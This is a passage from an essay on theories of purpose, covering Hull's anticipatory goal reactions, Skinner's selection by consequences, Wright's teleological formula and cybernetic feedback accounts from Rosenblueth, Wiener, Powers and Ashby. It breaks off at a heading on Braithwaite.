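How much this matters depends on whose desire we are discussing. Baumann suggests that desires on Russell's model are close to drives, and that animals certainly have desires of that kind. If a hungry rat would be equally content with any food, perhaps there is no point in asking which pellet it wanted. Baumann also thinks Russell noticed something important about people, because we come to know our own desires partly through what satisfies us. For example, a man who gets everything he says he wants and is never content has some reason to wonder whether he has understood his own desires.

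To explain Annie's behaviour, though, a behaviourist needs something that identifies ham as her goal before the sandwich arrives. Perry's notion of expectation would partly provide this. If she goes to the counter because she expects a ham sandwich there, we can say what she was after whether she gets ham, cheese or a punch in the stomach. But expectation alone isn't enough, since she also expects to queue and pay, and she isn't going for the sake of the queue. We would have to add that she would have stayed at home if she had expected only the queue, and would have taken another route if the usual door had been locked. This account doesn't require her to feel a craving, but it does require some state of her to be about ham even though the shop may have none.

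## Purpose as the product of past consequences

Perry needed the cat to have some state that is about the opening door. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, thought ordinary conditioning could produce such a state. This is the process by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a sound that had often accompanied food. B. F. Skinner, at Harvard, thought psychologists could do without the state and explain purposive behaviour by what had followed similar behaviour in the past. Both men explained an animal's behaviour by the results it has already had, rather than by the result it is heading for.

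### How Hull gets a rat through a maze

Gondra (2009), in *Neoconductismo y Teoría de la Gestalt* ("Neobehaviourism and Gestalt theory"), traces Hull's theory to a lecture that Hull heard Kurt Koffka give in January 1925. Koffka, a Gestalt psychologist, thought Watson's theory of learning by association was naive. Hull set out to show that association could explain even the intelligent behaviour that the Gestalt psychologists admired.

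Hull's first published account of purpose, in *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), identified it with a stimulus, typically hunger, that persists while everything around the animal changes. A rat's surroundings differ at every corner of a maze, but its stomach cramps at all of them, so hunger becomes linked to every movement on the way to the food. This can explain why a hungry rat keeps running, but not why an animal looks for one food in particular, since the hunger is the same whichever food is at the end.

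According to Gondra, Hull found the missing piece later in 1930, while he was trying to explain what the Gestalt psychologists called the attraction of a goal. He published it in 1931, and Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, derived it from six postulates as if it were a theorem in geometry. In a maze with food at the end of the left arm, it works like this:

1. The hungry rat reaches the food and eats. Eating has a large part, biting and swallowing, which requires food and which the rat cannot do while running. It also has a small part, such as salivating, which requires no food and does not interfere with running. Hull writes *r*G for the small part and calls it the fractional anticipatory goal reaction.
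2. The rat is hungry while it eats, so hunger becomes able to trigger *r*G by itself.
3. The rat is also hungry at the entrance. On later runs it therefore begins to salivate there, and *r*G has moved forward from the food to the start of the maze.
4. Salivating stimulates the rat's own mouth. Hull calls this internal stimulus *s*G.
5. *s*G is now present each time the rat makes a correct turn, and food follows, so conditioning links *s*G to those turns. Wrong turns bring no food, and their links weaken.
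6. On the next run *s*G helps to trigger the left turn. The rat reaches the food and eats, so a fragment of eating has brought about the whole of it.

*Clark Hull*, a short guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, calls this "a wildly complex explanation" for a simple piece of behaviour. But each step follows mechanically from the one before, and none involves a belief that turning left leads to food. An article from the British Psychological Society gives the everyday example of a youth whose need to urinate becomes desperate just as he reaches the toilet door.

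The fragment can be very small. Hull cites cats that Thorndike let out of a box only when they licked themselves. Once they had learned this, the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head and a movement or two of the tongue. According to Hull, this happened because the lick only had to be visible to Thorndike and no longer had to clean any fur.

### An idea under another name

Hull believed that *r*G was "the physical basis of expectation, of intent, of purpose, and of guiding ideas". The encyclopedia entry *Hull, Clark L* explains that he accepted ideas and purposes as obvious features of behaviour and denied only that they are its basic units. Hull kept the causal role that James had given to the idea of an end, but assigned it to a bit of salivation, which exists before the turn it causes and which an experimenter can in principle measure. He left consciousness out because he had found no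 theorem it would help him derive, and he invited anyone who disagreed to produce a rival system.

Hull also had a theorem about disappointment. The psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh had trained monkeys to find one kind of food and then secretly substituted another, which they would normally have eaten. They tended to refuse it. On Hull's account, a monkey heading for a banana arrives already making a fragment of its banana-eating response. When it finds lettuce instead, it cannot complete the response. This frustration also weakens its other tendencies to eat, and its already weak tendency to eat lettuce becomes too weak for the monkey to act on.

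The derivation requires the fragment for banana to differ from the fragment for lettuce. So the monkey is in a state that is specific to bananas, occurs when no banana is present, and tends to make the monkey eat one. Such a state is very nearly a directive representation, which is why critics think Hull reintroduced the idea of the goal under another name. Gondra, who is sympathetic to Hull, classes *r*G among his "cognitive constructs".

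Hull can reply that *s*G triggers the left turn because the two have occurred together before food. If an ear twitch had happened to accompany the same turns, it would steer the rat just as well, and nobody would say that the twitch was about food. But it may be reasonable to say so. If a particular twitch occurred only on the way to bananas, guided the monkey to them and made it refuse lettuce, it could fairly be said to stand for bananas. It wouldn't need to resemble a banana, since the word "banana" doesn't either.

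Hull's account was easier to test than those that appealed to ideas, because saliva can be collected. In 1964, Gaylord Ellison and Jerzy Konorski collected it from dogs that had to press a panel nine times to turn on a signal, which was followed by food a few seconds later. The dogs hardly salivated while pressing, but did salivate while they waited for the food, so salivation was not guiding the presses. A follower of Hull can say that some other fragment of eating was, but Hull (1934) had admitted in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* that experimenters knew very little about what other fragments there are. In a 1930 footnote, he had also allowed that the movement might shrink to nothing and leave only a trace in the nervous system, though he thought this improbable. If it does, the trace is an inner state that stands in for absent food and guides the animal towards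 it, and the dispute with representational theories is mostly about how such states arise.

### Skinner on purpose and selection

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Skinner regarded inner processes as more behaviour in need of explanation, though he did not deny that they exist. He studied what he called *operants*, units of behaviour, such as pressing a bar, that an animal produces now and then without training. If food follows a press, the animal presses more often. A consequence that has this effect is a *reinforcer*.

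In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner discusses a man who is opening drawers and looking under magazines. The man says that he is looking for his glasses. Skinner takes this remark to be about the past and present, although it seems to explain the man's behaviour by a future event, finding the glasses. The man has lost his glasses, and when he has behaved like this before, he has found glasses. The missing glasses have no influence on the search, wherever they are.

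In the same book, Skinner compared this process with natural selection, and Catania (2003), in *B. F. Skinner's Science and Human Behavior*, thinks this may be Skinner's earliest such comparison. Skinner made it the subject of *Selection by consequences* (1981). Eyes look designed for seeing. Darwin explained that animals varied, that those with slightly better eyes left more offspring, and that eyes are common now because of what earlier eyes did for the animals that had them. An untrained rat's turns in a maze also vary. The rat comes to make the turns that lead to food more often, so today's left turn occurs because earlier left turns led to food. Skinner added a further kind of selection, in which cultural practices survive because of what they do for the group.

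Natural selection prepares an animal only for a future that resembles its ancestors' past, as Skinner pointed out in a new preface to *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*. He regarded operant conditioning as an evolved remedy for this limitation, because it allows consequences to select behaviour within one lifetime. For example, a rat can learn to press a lever in an afternoon, even if its ancestors never saw one.

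Skinner sometimes seems to explain purpose and sometimes to abolish it. He wrote in 1986 that "operant behavior is the field of intention, purpose, and expectation", but in the preface he wrote that "Selection replaces purpose". *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences*, which is built around the 1986 remark, concludes that selection is neither mechanistic nor teleological, and counts explanations by mental causes as teleological. Much of the apparent conflict is about labels. Skinner plainly rejected two supposed causes of the rat's turn, the future meal and an inner picture of it. He could still distinguish what the rat does for food from what it merely does on the way, because food has strengthened only the first.

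### Rachlin's long patterns

Howard Rachlin, an American psychologist who began by studying operants, agreed with Skinner that purposes are not inner causes, but he located them in long-term patterns of behaviour rather than in past consequences. He set out this view, which he called *teleological behaviourism*, in the early 1990s. A man swinging a hammer may also be driving a nail, laying a floor, building a house and providing for his family. Rachlin borrows from Aristotle the idea that each wider activity is the purpose of the narrower ones. The man's wish to provide for his family is then the whole pattern of his conduct over years, and the swing of the hammer is part of that pattern as a note is part of a tune. Someone who watches for ten seconds may not know whether he is building a house or a stage set, and would need to watch for longer to find out.

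Rachlin's account suits self-control well. We learn little about whether a man wants to be sober from one refused drink, and he may be wrong about it himself, but we learn a lot from a year of his evenings. The account is a poor fit for interrupted projects. If a builder dies after laying one plank, there never was a pattern of house-building, yet he was surely building a house. Rachlin can point to the land he had bought and the plans he had drawn, or to what he would have done next. But if he would have gone on to build the walls, something about him on that day made this likely, and other people call that his intention.

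### Wright's formula

The American philosopher Larry Wright found a form of words that fits both Darwin's cases and Skinner's. He developed it in his article *Functions* (1973) and his book *Teleological Explanations* (1976). An agent does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if

- *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
- *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

Perry's 1917 condition was almost the same, but Wright's "tends" removes the appearance that the future causes the present. The rat turns left because turning left tends to get food in this maze. That was already true before the rat set off, and it holds even if the box is empty today. The turn also tends to tire the rat, but the rat does not turn left because of that, so tiredness is not the goal.

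Wright's formula does not specify how the tendency influences behaviour, so one can accept it without being a behaviourist. In learning, the tendency works through the rat's own earlier runs. In natural selection, it works through ancestors. A young rabbit freezes when a hawk passes over because freezing tends to keep hawks from noticing rabbits, and rabbits that froze lived to breed. When someone fetches a ladder to reach a hat, the tendency works through her understanding of what ladders do.

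This breadth makes it harder to distinguish goals from functions. In Wright's parallel formula for functions, the function of *X* is *Z* when *X* is there because it does *Z*, and *Z* results from *X*'s being there. This correctly makes pumping blood the heart's function. But the heartbeat also occurs because it tends to circulate the blood, so circulation would count as the heart's goal if Wright did not restrict his formula for goals to behaviour. One could instead require the consequences to have shaped the act within the individual's lifetime. Thorndike's trained cat would then have a goal, while a rabbit's freezing at its first hawk would have only a function.

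Wright's and Skinner's accounts also differ on the behaviour in a 1948 experiment, in which Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Most of them developed odd rituals. One turned anticlockwise between feeds, and another thrust its head into a corner of the cage. Skinner's explanation was that food had happened to arrive just after the movement and had strengthened it, though John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag argued in 1971 that much of this was just what pigeons do while they wait for food. If Skinner was right, the turning is an operant like any other. By Wright's formula, however, the pigeon does not turn for the sake of food, because turning has no tendency to produce any. The formula also implies that a person who dances to bring rain does not dance for the sake of rain. Most people would say that the dancer does, and the natural repair is to say that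 the dancer *believes* the dance tends to bring rain, which makes the purpose depend on a representation.

### A first attempt

Theories that explain purpose by past consequences have obvious difficulty explaining a new act. Hull worried about this early, because of Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with apes on Tenerife. In one, an ape uses a short stick to pull in a longer one, then uses the longer one to get fruit. In a note of May 1925, which Gondra quotes, Hull supposed that the ape had already learned to get bananas with sticks. In his explanation, it first tries the short stick on the fruit and fails. Reaching for a stick is much like reaching for a banana, so the old habit transfers to the longer stick.

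By 1934 he could do better, and even put in illustrative numbers. Suppose a rat already knows a short and a long route to food from running about in open space, and prefers the short one. *s*G is linked to the first step of the short route with a strength of 8 units and to the first step of the long route with a strength of 4. Now the rat is put down somewhere unfamiliar and happens to reach food by the long route. After a few repetitions the new surroundings trigger *r*G, and so *s*G. They have also become slightly linked to the first step of the long route, as has whatever drive the rat is under, which adds 0.5 each:

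long route: 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5

short route: 8

The rat therefore switches to the short route, which it has never taken in this place. Hull found a real case in an experiment with one sighted dog and two dogs blind from their first days of life. After the dogs learned to open a food box, the experimenter turned it in stages, moving the door to a different corner each time. With the door in its third position, the sighted dog went straight to it after seven trials, but the blind dogs were still going the long way round after more than forty. Hull's explanation is that the blind dogs had never had the chance to build up a good stock of alternative routes.

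Generalisation from similar cases explains many first attempts. But every act resembles some earlier act in some respect, so a theorist who chooses the respect afterwards can explain anything. Hull at least said in advance what experience was needed, and so risked being wrong. He suggested rearing rats in the dark, in hammocks, with their legs on a small treadmill, so that they would get exercise without going anywhere. If he was right, these rats should be worse at switching routes.

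### A goal that nobody has reached

Several expeditions had tried to climb Everest before 1953, but nobody was known to have reached the summit. No climber's past included that result, so it had not strengthened any climber's behaviour. Reaching the summit could not even be a goal by Hull's definition, because he defines a goal as a reinforcing state of affairs and *r*G as a fragment of what the animal does when it reaches that state.

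The best reply is that people climb Everest because of what happened when they climbed other things. They had enjoyed smaller summits, received praise, and learned to follow plans and instructions that brought rewards at the end. This history probably explains why they became mountaineers, but not why Everest was their goal, since another peak would have offered the same enjoyment and much the same praise. Rachlin's account explains the choice better, because years of permits, maps and oxygen trials fit Everest and no other mountain.

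Wright's formula allows new goals, provided that the acts tend to bring them about, but it has trouble with impossible ones. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to construct, with ruler and compasses, a square equal in area to a given circle, which mathematicians later proved cannot be done. Nothing he drew tended to produce such a square. We could explain his persistence by saying that he was really after the kind of success that earlier proofs had brought him, but this would not distinguish squaring the circle from any other problem he might have worked on.

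### A result that has lost its value

A man moves office and on Monday drives to the old one. The drive has the same history as Friday's, when he was going to work. A theory that defines purpose by that history must say that he is driving in order to reach the old office, though he would be annoyed to find himself there.

Defenders of the historical view can say that this is what a habit is, and that the comparison with selection explains it. Vestigial organs have lost their use but persist for a while because of what they did for earlier generations. Likewise, driving to the old office is a vestige of purposive behaviour, and it will die out once it is no longer reinforced. Wright's "because" would then have to mean that the tendency still helps to maintain the behaviour, not only that it once did.

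It is harder to explain by past consequences why an animal stops at once. Experimenters can train a rat to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, make the food repulsive by following a meal of it with illness. Under some conditions the rat presses less at the very next test, before any press has led to the repulsive food. Pressing had only ever led to good food, so its past consequences don't explain the change. Skinner would have to include the later meal and illness in his description of the rat, and explain how they affect its response to a lever that was absent at the time. Hull can explain this. If the lever triggers part of the eating response, and the food now makes the rat gag, the lever may instead trigger part of the gagging response, and the rat backs away. But this explanation works only because the partial response links the lever to that particular food.

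## Purpose as regulation and feedback

Hull and Skinner explained the rat's left turn by what had followed earlier left turns. A regulating system works on a shorter timescale. It responds to the gap between the current state and a target, regardless of what happened earlier. Physiologists knew of many such processes in the body, and in 1943 a physiologist and two colleagues from other fields used the idea to define purpose.

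### Steadiness without wanting

Walter Cannon, who had told his Harvard students that purposive movements need not be intended, later studied how the body keeps its own condition steady, which he called *homeostasis*. A body that grows too warm sweats, and one that grows too cold shivers and burns fuel faster. When blood sugar runs low between meals, the liver releases stored sugar. When blood sugar rises after a meal, insulin makes the tissues take it up. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains that the body also holds its blood pressure steady by changing the heart rate and the width of the blood vessels.

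This kind of regulation does not require conscious desire. Someone who has never heard of blood sugar regulates it as well as a doctor does, even while asleep. Yet the process looks purposive from outside, because the result stays nearly the same while the circumstances and the means vary. A conscious desire can also take over part of the regulation, as when a shivering man fetches a coat. Cannon nevertheless used the word "purpose" sparingly. According to *The Things We Do*, it is missing from the index of his best-known book, *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932).

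Engineers had long built devices that work in a similar way. When a toilet tank drains, a float sinks and opens a valve. Water flows in, the float rises, and the valve closes. This is *negative feedback*, in which the gap between the present state and a target drives action that reduces the gap. The target is called the *reference value*. In the tank it is the water level at which the valve closes, and a plumber can change it by moving the float along its rod. In *positive feedback*, the action widens the gap, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl.

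The body's reference values can change too. A person developing a fever shivers at 38 degrees, which is too warm for a healthy body, because the illness has raised the target. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, describes homeostasis as feedback control with a fairly constant reference value, and interprets the brainless frog that wipes acid from its skin in the same way. The frog tolerates almost no acid, so a drop creates a gap between the actual level and the reference value, and wiping closes it. This explains why the frog keeps wiping until the acid is gone, but not how it switches to another foot.

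### The classification of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed feedback, an idea from physiology and engineering, as a general account of purpose. Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist who had worked with Cannon. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current and an intended state.

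They begin much as Holt did, with what an observer can detect from outside. An object's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, its input is any outside event that modifies it, and its behaviour is any change it undergoes in relation to its surroundings. They leave its internal structure out on purpose. Then they divide behaviour four times:

- Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy, and otherwise *passive*. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, since the moving air keeps it up.
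- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise *random*. By a goal they mean a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal modify it on the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees during the strike to reach its muscles in time, so the strike is purposeful without being teleological.
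- Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if the object heads for where its target is going to be. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, but a cat cuts a running mouse off. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee two paths.

They speculate that other mammals may manage only the lower orders of prediction, and that this may be part of what sets humans apart.

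The third division is hard to reconcile with their remark, in introducing it, that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. If so, the snake's strike should not be purposeful. They explain that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time", and the snake did see the frog before it struck. But a signal that arrives before the movement and never corrects it isn't feedback in their restricted sense. A gunner who aims once and fires also receives a signal from the target. It seems best to treat feedback as their account of teleological behaviour, and to accept that their account of other purposeful behaviour is less developed.

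### A torpedo, a clock and a glass of water

Rosenblueth and his co-authors use a clock and a torpedo to answer some philosophers' objection that if any machine has a purpose, then every machine does. A clockmaker has a purpose in making a clock, but the clock's hands do not move toward any particular final condition. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship's propellers turns when the ship turns, and it adjusts its movement at each moment according to how far off course it is. They call machines like the torpedo intrinsically purposeful, meaning that the purpose belongs to how the machine works and not just to the person who uses it.

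This account avoids the old worry that a goal would have to cause events that come before it, because the present error turns the rudder. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore see no conflict between teleology and determinism, and propose using "teleological" as a synonym for "controlled by negative feedback".

Their evidence that people work in this way too comes from neurology. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, may show no obvious symptoms at rest. When a doctor asks him to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand begins to swing, and the swings grow as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. A light-seeking machine behaves in the same way if its corrections are too strong or come too late. It overshoots the light, receives an even larger error signal from the other side, overshoots further, and finally misses altogether. They suggested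 from this likeness that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

This is good evidence about how people carry out their purposes but weaker evidence about what having a purpose is, and it may even count against their definition. The patient's feedback has become positive at the frequency of his swings, so by the definition his hand is no longer pursuing a goal, yet he is plainly still trying to drink. They could reply by looking for feedback on a larger scale. If he puts the glass down and asks for a straw, he is still correcting an error, only more slowly.

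### Interpretation or physiological fact

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. Almost anything may be interpreted this way, and the paper admits that the wording is vague. It defends the definition by arguing that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact". When a man decides to drink, he selects the purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. An experimenter who stimulates the motor area of the brain produces movements but does not, in the paper's words, "trip a purpose".

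These two statements are hard to reconcile. If purpose is a matter of interpretation, two observers can disagree about the torpedo without either being wrong. But if it is a physiological fact, something in the man makes one interpretation correct, and we need an account of what corresponds to it in the torpedo. The defence also starts from our awareness of voluntary activity, as James might have, which is an odd choice for a behaviourist.

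The method has a second difficulty. It is meant to ignore what is inside an object, but feedback is a way of connecting parts. If one torpedo homes on a ship and another runs through a fixed series of turns that happens to match the ship's course, an observer sees two identical tracks and cannot tell from them which torpedo uses feedback.

The behaviourist can answer this by intervening. If the ship makes an unplanned turn, one torpedo will follow it and the other will carry on and miss. The behaviourist method covers every relation between input and output, including those that only an experiment reveals, so part of the difference can be observed from outside.

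### What a heated room controls

Suppose a heater warms a room by 9 × (20 − *T*) degrees above what the room would otherwise be, where *T* is the room's present temperature in Celsius. The reference value is 20. On a day when the unheated room would be at 10 degrees, the temperature settles where

*T* = 10 + 9 × (20 − *T*)

10*T* = 190

*T* = 19

Now suppose the weather turns colder, so that the unheated room would be at 0. Then *T* = 0 + 9 × (20 − *T*), which gives *T* = 18. The change in weather would have cooled the room by 10 degrees without feedback, but it cools it by only 1. The multiplier 9 is the *loop gain*. In general, a loop gain of *G* reduces the effect of any disturbance to 1/(1 + *G*) of what it would be without feedback. With a gain of 99, the same change in weather would cool the room by a tenth of a degree.

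The room never reaches 20, because at 20 the heater would be off. If the goal were the condition the system ends up in, it would be 19 on one day and 18 on the next, even though nobody had changed the heater's setting. The reference value is a better candidate, and an observer can work it out without opening the heater. The heating adds 9 degrees when the room is at 19 and 18 degrees when it is at 18, so it would add nothing at 20, which is the reference value.

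The American control theorist William Powers built a psychology on this kind of reasoning, known as *perceptual control theory*. His test for what a system controls runs as follows:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Work out how far some disturbance would shift that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable shifts about as far as predicted, the guess was wrong.
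4. If it shifts much less, check that the system's own action cancels the disturbance, and that this stops when the system can no longer sense the variable.

The heater passes the test for temperature, which shifts by 1 degree where physics predicts 10. The heater also dries the air, but it does not respond when someone brings in a humidifier, so dry air is only a side effect. Behaviour has many results, and the test picks out those that the system defends, which is real progress on a problem that troubled Holt and Russell.

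### Powers on rats, birds and screens

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, tried the approach on people. Practised subjects watched a bar of light on a screen and moved a control stick while a computer added a slowly varying random disturbance to the bar's position. They opposed the disturbance with a loop gain of about 30 or more, so only about three per cent of it affected the bar's position.

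He drew a general lesson that he thought Wiener's followers had missed: a control system controls what it senses, and varies its output as much as necessary to do so. Suppose a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head turns its head to follow a passing bug. The bird is keeping the bug's image in place on its retina. If it tracks well, the image hardly moves, so there is almost no change in stimulation through which the bug's movement could cause the turn. An experimenter who plots head movement against bug movement gets a very straight line, but learns more about optics than about the bird's nervous system.

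Powers applied the same reasoning to Skinner's laboratory experiments. A rat that controls its food supply at 2 pellets a minute, and must press a lever 10 times for each pellet, will press 20 times a minute. If the experimenter requires 20 presses per pellet, it should press 40 times a minute. If she keeps the requirement at 10 but adds one free pellet a minute, it should press only 10 times, and with two free pellets a minute it should stop. If food strengthens pressing, as Skinner would say, it is puzzling that a rat presses faster when each press yields less food, whereas a control system must do so. Real rats compensate only up to a point. When each pellet requires enough presses, they settle for less food and eventually give up. Powers allowed for this by treating extreme effort as a further disturbance, which is reasonable but makes the theory easier to fit to whatever the rat does.

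Powers also thought that living things differ from most machines in where the reference value comes from. A thermostat's owner sets its reference value from outside. The subject at the screen could decide to hold the bar two centimetres above the mark, and the experimenter could only stop and repeat the instructions. Powers wrote that purpose is another name for such an internal reference signal, and that observers know it only indirectly, from the states the organism prefers.

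The claim that people control only what they sense is harder to accept. A man who insures his life wants his children to have money after his death, which he will never perceive. Powers can say that the man controls his present perception of being insured. But if a swindler offered him a convincing forgery of the policy, he would refuse it to protect his children's income.

### Ashby's homeostat

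Perry's objection about the electrician who connects the thermostat to an air conditioner still applies to the heated room. The system corrects the temperature, but nothing in it would correct a mistake in how it does so, such as the electrician's faulty connection.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the *homeostat*. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, dates it to 1947 and describes it as four linked electrical units that together resist outside disturbances. Each unit's needle influenced the others, and as long as the needles stayed near the middle, the machine behaved like an ordinary feedback system. When a needle strayed too far, a switch kept changing that unit's connections at random until the needles settled. If Ashby reversed one of the connections, as an electrician might do to a thermostat, the machine became unstable, stepped through new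 settings, and generally reached one that restored stability.

The homeostat keeps arrangements that lead to stability and drops those that don't, which is close to Perry's docility. It learns poorly because it searches blindly and keeps no record of what it has tried. Even so, it shows that a machine's way of pursuing a target can depend on whether that way succeeds, and no one who has examined the wiring would suppose that feeling is involved. The target itself is fixed, because Ashby built the machine to keep its needles near the middle.

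### The exchange of 1950

Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) made *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) famous. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued, with some hostility, that the 1943 paper's definitions fit almost anything. The paper defines behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a perfectly still object behaves if other things move around it. It defines a goal by a "correlation" with another object or event, but doesn't explain the word. In the ordinary sense, any two things that stand in some mutual relation are correlated.

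The same problem arises if a clock's spring fails at the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve. The clock was active and reached a final condition that has a definite correlation in time with another event. By these criteria, stopping was its goal, so they no longer distinguish the clock from the torpedo. Taylor also described a torpedo tied by its nose to a ship that tows it. The torpedo follows the ship wherever it goes, and any sideways drift soon corrects itself. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without implicitly referring to the purposes of the people who use it.

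Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same volume of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he objected to almost everything in their paper. They thought some of his points were merely verbal and others were based on outdated physics. They maintained their main claim that purpose is useful to science only if we can recognise it from the act, without speculating about what sort of thing is acting. They asked the reader to imagine a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down, and to consider whether our analysis of its behaviour would be importantly different if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering it instead of a driver.

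Whether a driver or a mechanism controls the car probably makes no difference to the steering. In either case the car swerves when the man swerves, and someone who wants to escape it needs the same advice. A difference may appear over a longer stretch of behaviour. Suppose the driver is chasing a man who cheated him, then sees that this is the man's twin brother. He brakes, whereas a mechanism that tracks a human shape drives on. Rosenblueth and Wiener could treat this as one more relation between input and output, and build a mechanism that tells the twins apart. But to explain why the driver brakes, it is natural to mention who he thought the man was.

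Taylor took roughly this line in his rejoinder, which followed directly. He conceded that the reply had cleared up some difficulties and accepted their complaint that he had never said what he meant by purpose, but he did not see how this omission weakened his criticisms. He pointed out that Perry had examined practically the same thesis more than thirty years earlier and had discussed thermostats too. He also noted that we learn other people's purposes by watching them but do not need to watch ourselves to learn our own.

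Taylor held that behaviour is purposive when the agent desires some future state of affairs and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He did not require the agent to be aware of either. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, although he had never thought about it, and Taylor allowed unnoticed desires in the same way. So the most persistent early critic of the feedback theory objected that the torpedo lacked beliefs and desires, which are states with content, not that it lacked conscious feeling.

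Taylor was right about the wording of the definitions, but much of the problem can be fixed by dropping the talk of final conditions and correlations and keeping control by error, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had in mind anyway. The clock then no longer counts as purposeful, because if someone holds its hands back for five minutes on New Year's Eve, it does not speed up to make up the time. The towed torpedo is also excluded, because the ship supplies the energy and the torpedo's behaviour is therefore passive. But a torpedo with a motor that winds in the rope is active, follows every turn of the ship, and reaches it. Explaining why this isn't homing requires an account of what feedback is.

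### What counts as feedback

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that both sides in this dispute had relied on a more or less intuitive concept of feedback. They had argued about behaviourism and the word "teleological", but had given little scrutiny to feedback, the concept their arguments depended on.

A cup of coffee cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's, and the cooling reduces that difference. Formally, this is negative feedback with the room's temperature as the reference value. If we accept that description, the coffee has a goal and Taylor's objection applies again.

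The coffee fails Powers's test. In a room that is 10 degrees colder, it ends up 10 degrees colder, so it isn't regulating its temperature. A marble at the bottom of a bowl does resist disturbance. It moves less when pushed with a finger than it would on a table, and it rolls back when the finger is removed. The last step of the test, interfering with the sensor, is meant for such cases. The marble has no sensor to interfere with, whereas a warm cloth over a thermostat's sensor immediately ruins its control of the room's temperature. A thermostat also uses a small signal to release a large store of energy, while the marble has only the energy from the push.

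These are sensible distinctions, but each requires some knowledge of the parts, and it also matters where we draw the boundary. A thermostat on its own is a switch that responds to temperature, with no loop in it. When we include the heater and the room, the loop is entirely inside the system, and the only input is the weather. The feedback appears when we divide the whole in a particular way and trace the influence around the loop. It is still real, just as a river's watershed is real even though we need a map to see it. But the 1943 method classified behaviour and ignored structure, so it cannot identify feedback, the concept its inventors cared about most.

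Falk (1981), in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, defended negative feedback against Taylor as the right analysis of purposiveness, and appealed to evolution to explain how organisms came to have feedback systems. He held that evolution itself is neither purposive nor a feedback system. His defence includes a theory of natural signs, which suggests that he did not expect feedback to explain purposiveness without some account of how one thing can indicate another.

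### Is a reference value a representation?

The paper of 1943 speaks of "signals from the goal". For the torpedo this sounds right, since the noise does come from the ship. But the ship is only the target. The goal is the collision, which lies in the future and sends out nothing. In the heated room there is not even a target object, because no signal can come from a temperature of 20 degrees while the room is at 15. What reaches the thermostat is information about the present, and the goal enters through the reference value. (Goals that exist nowhere at all later became a standard objection to the whole approach.)

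Yin calls the set temperature of a thermostat "a representation of a future state". There is a case for this. If someone turns the dial to 25 in a room at 10 degrees, part of the device enters a state that corresponds to a temperature the room does not have. This state helps to bring that temperature about, and it goes unfulfilled if the furnace is broken. A directive representation does much the same. This account also does not require consciousness, since no one supposes that the thermostat feels cold.

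However, not every feedback system has a part like the dial. Our heater supplies 9 × (20 − *T*), which is the same as 180 − 9*T*, so an engineer could build it from a constant heat source and a cooling device that gets stronger as the room warms up. This machine would behave identically and pass the same tests, but no part of it would be set to 20 or compare the room's temperature with anything. The number 20 would only be part of our description of the machine. Similarly, the float, rod and valve in the toilet tank together determine the level at which the water stops. If we say that this arrangement represents the level, it is hard to see why a dam doesn't represent the height of its lake.

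Control by negative feedback does not guarantee that a system represents its goal, even when it makes clear what it means for the system to miss its target. The case for representation is stronger when the reference value is a separate state that can change while the rest of the system stays the same. The fever patient has such a state, and so does Powers's subject who shifts the bar two centimetres because he feels like it.

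A rat learns that a maze has food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. It goes left when hungry and right when thirsty, though the junction looks the same each time. Something in the rat therefore seems to determine whether reaching the food or the water would close the gap between its current state and its goal. A control theorist can call this a change of reference value, but will find it hard to specify the old and new values without mentioning food and water.

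## Purpose as reaching one end by many routes

In the mid-twentieth century, Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel defined goal-directedness by what a system would do in different circumstances. A definition based on feedback requires looking inside a system to decide whether it has a purpose. All three thought this unnecessary and left the mechanism for others to discover.

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, treats the three as one family and uses a falcon hunting over a field to illustrate what they share. The falcon heads for its prey wherever it starts. This is *plasticity*, the capacity to reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. If the prey moves or something blocks the way, the falcon changes course. Writers in this tradition call such compensation *persistence*. They use the word more strictly than Tolman, whose kitten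 persisted simply by hitting about until it got out.

### Braithwaite's plasticity

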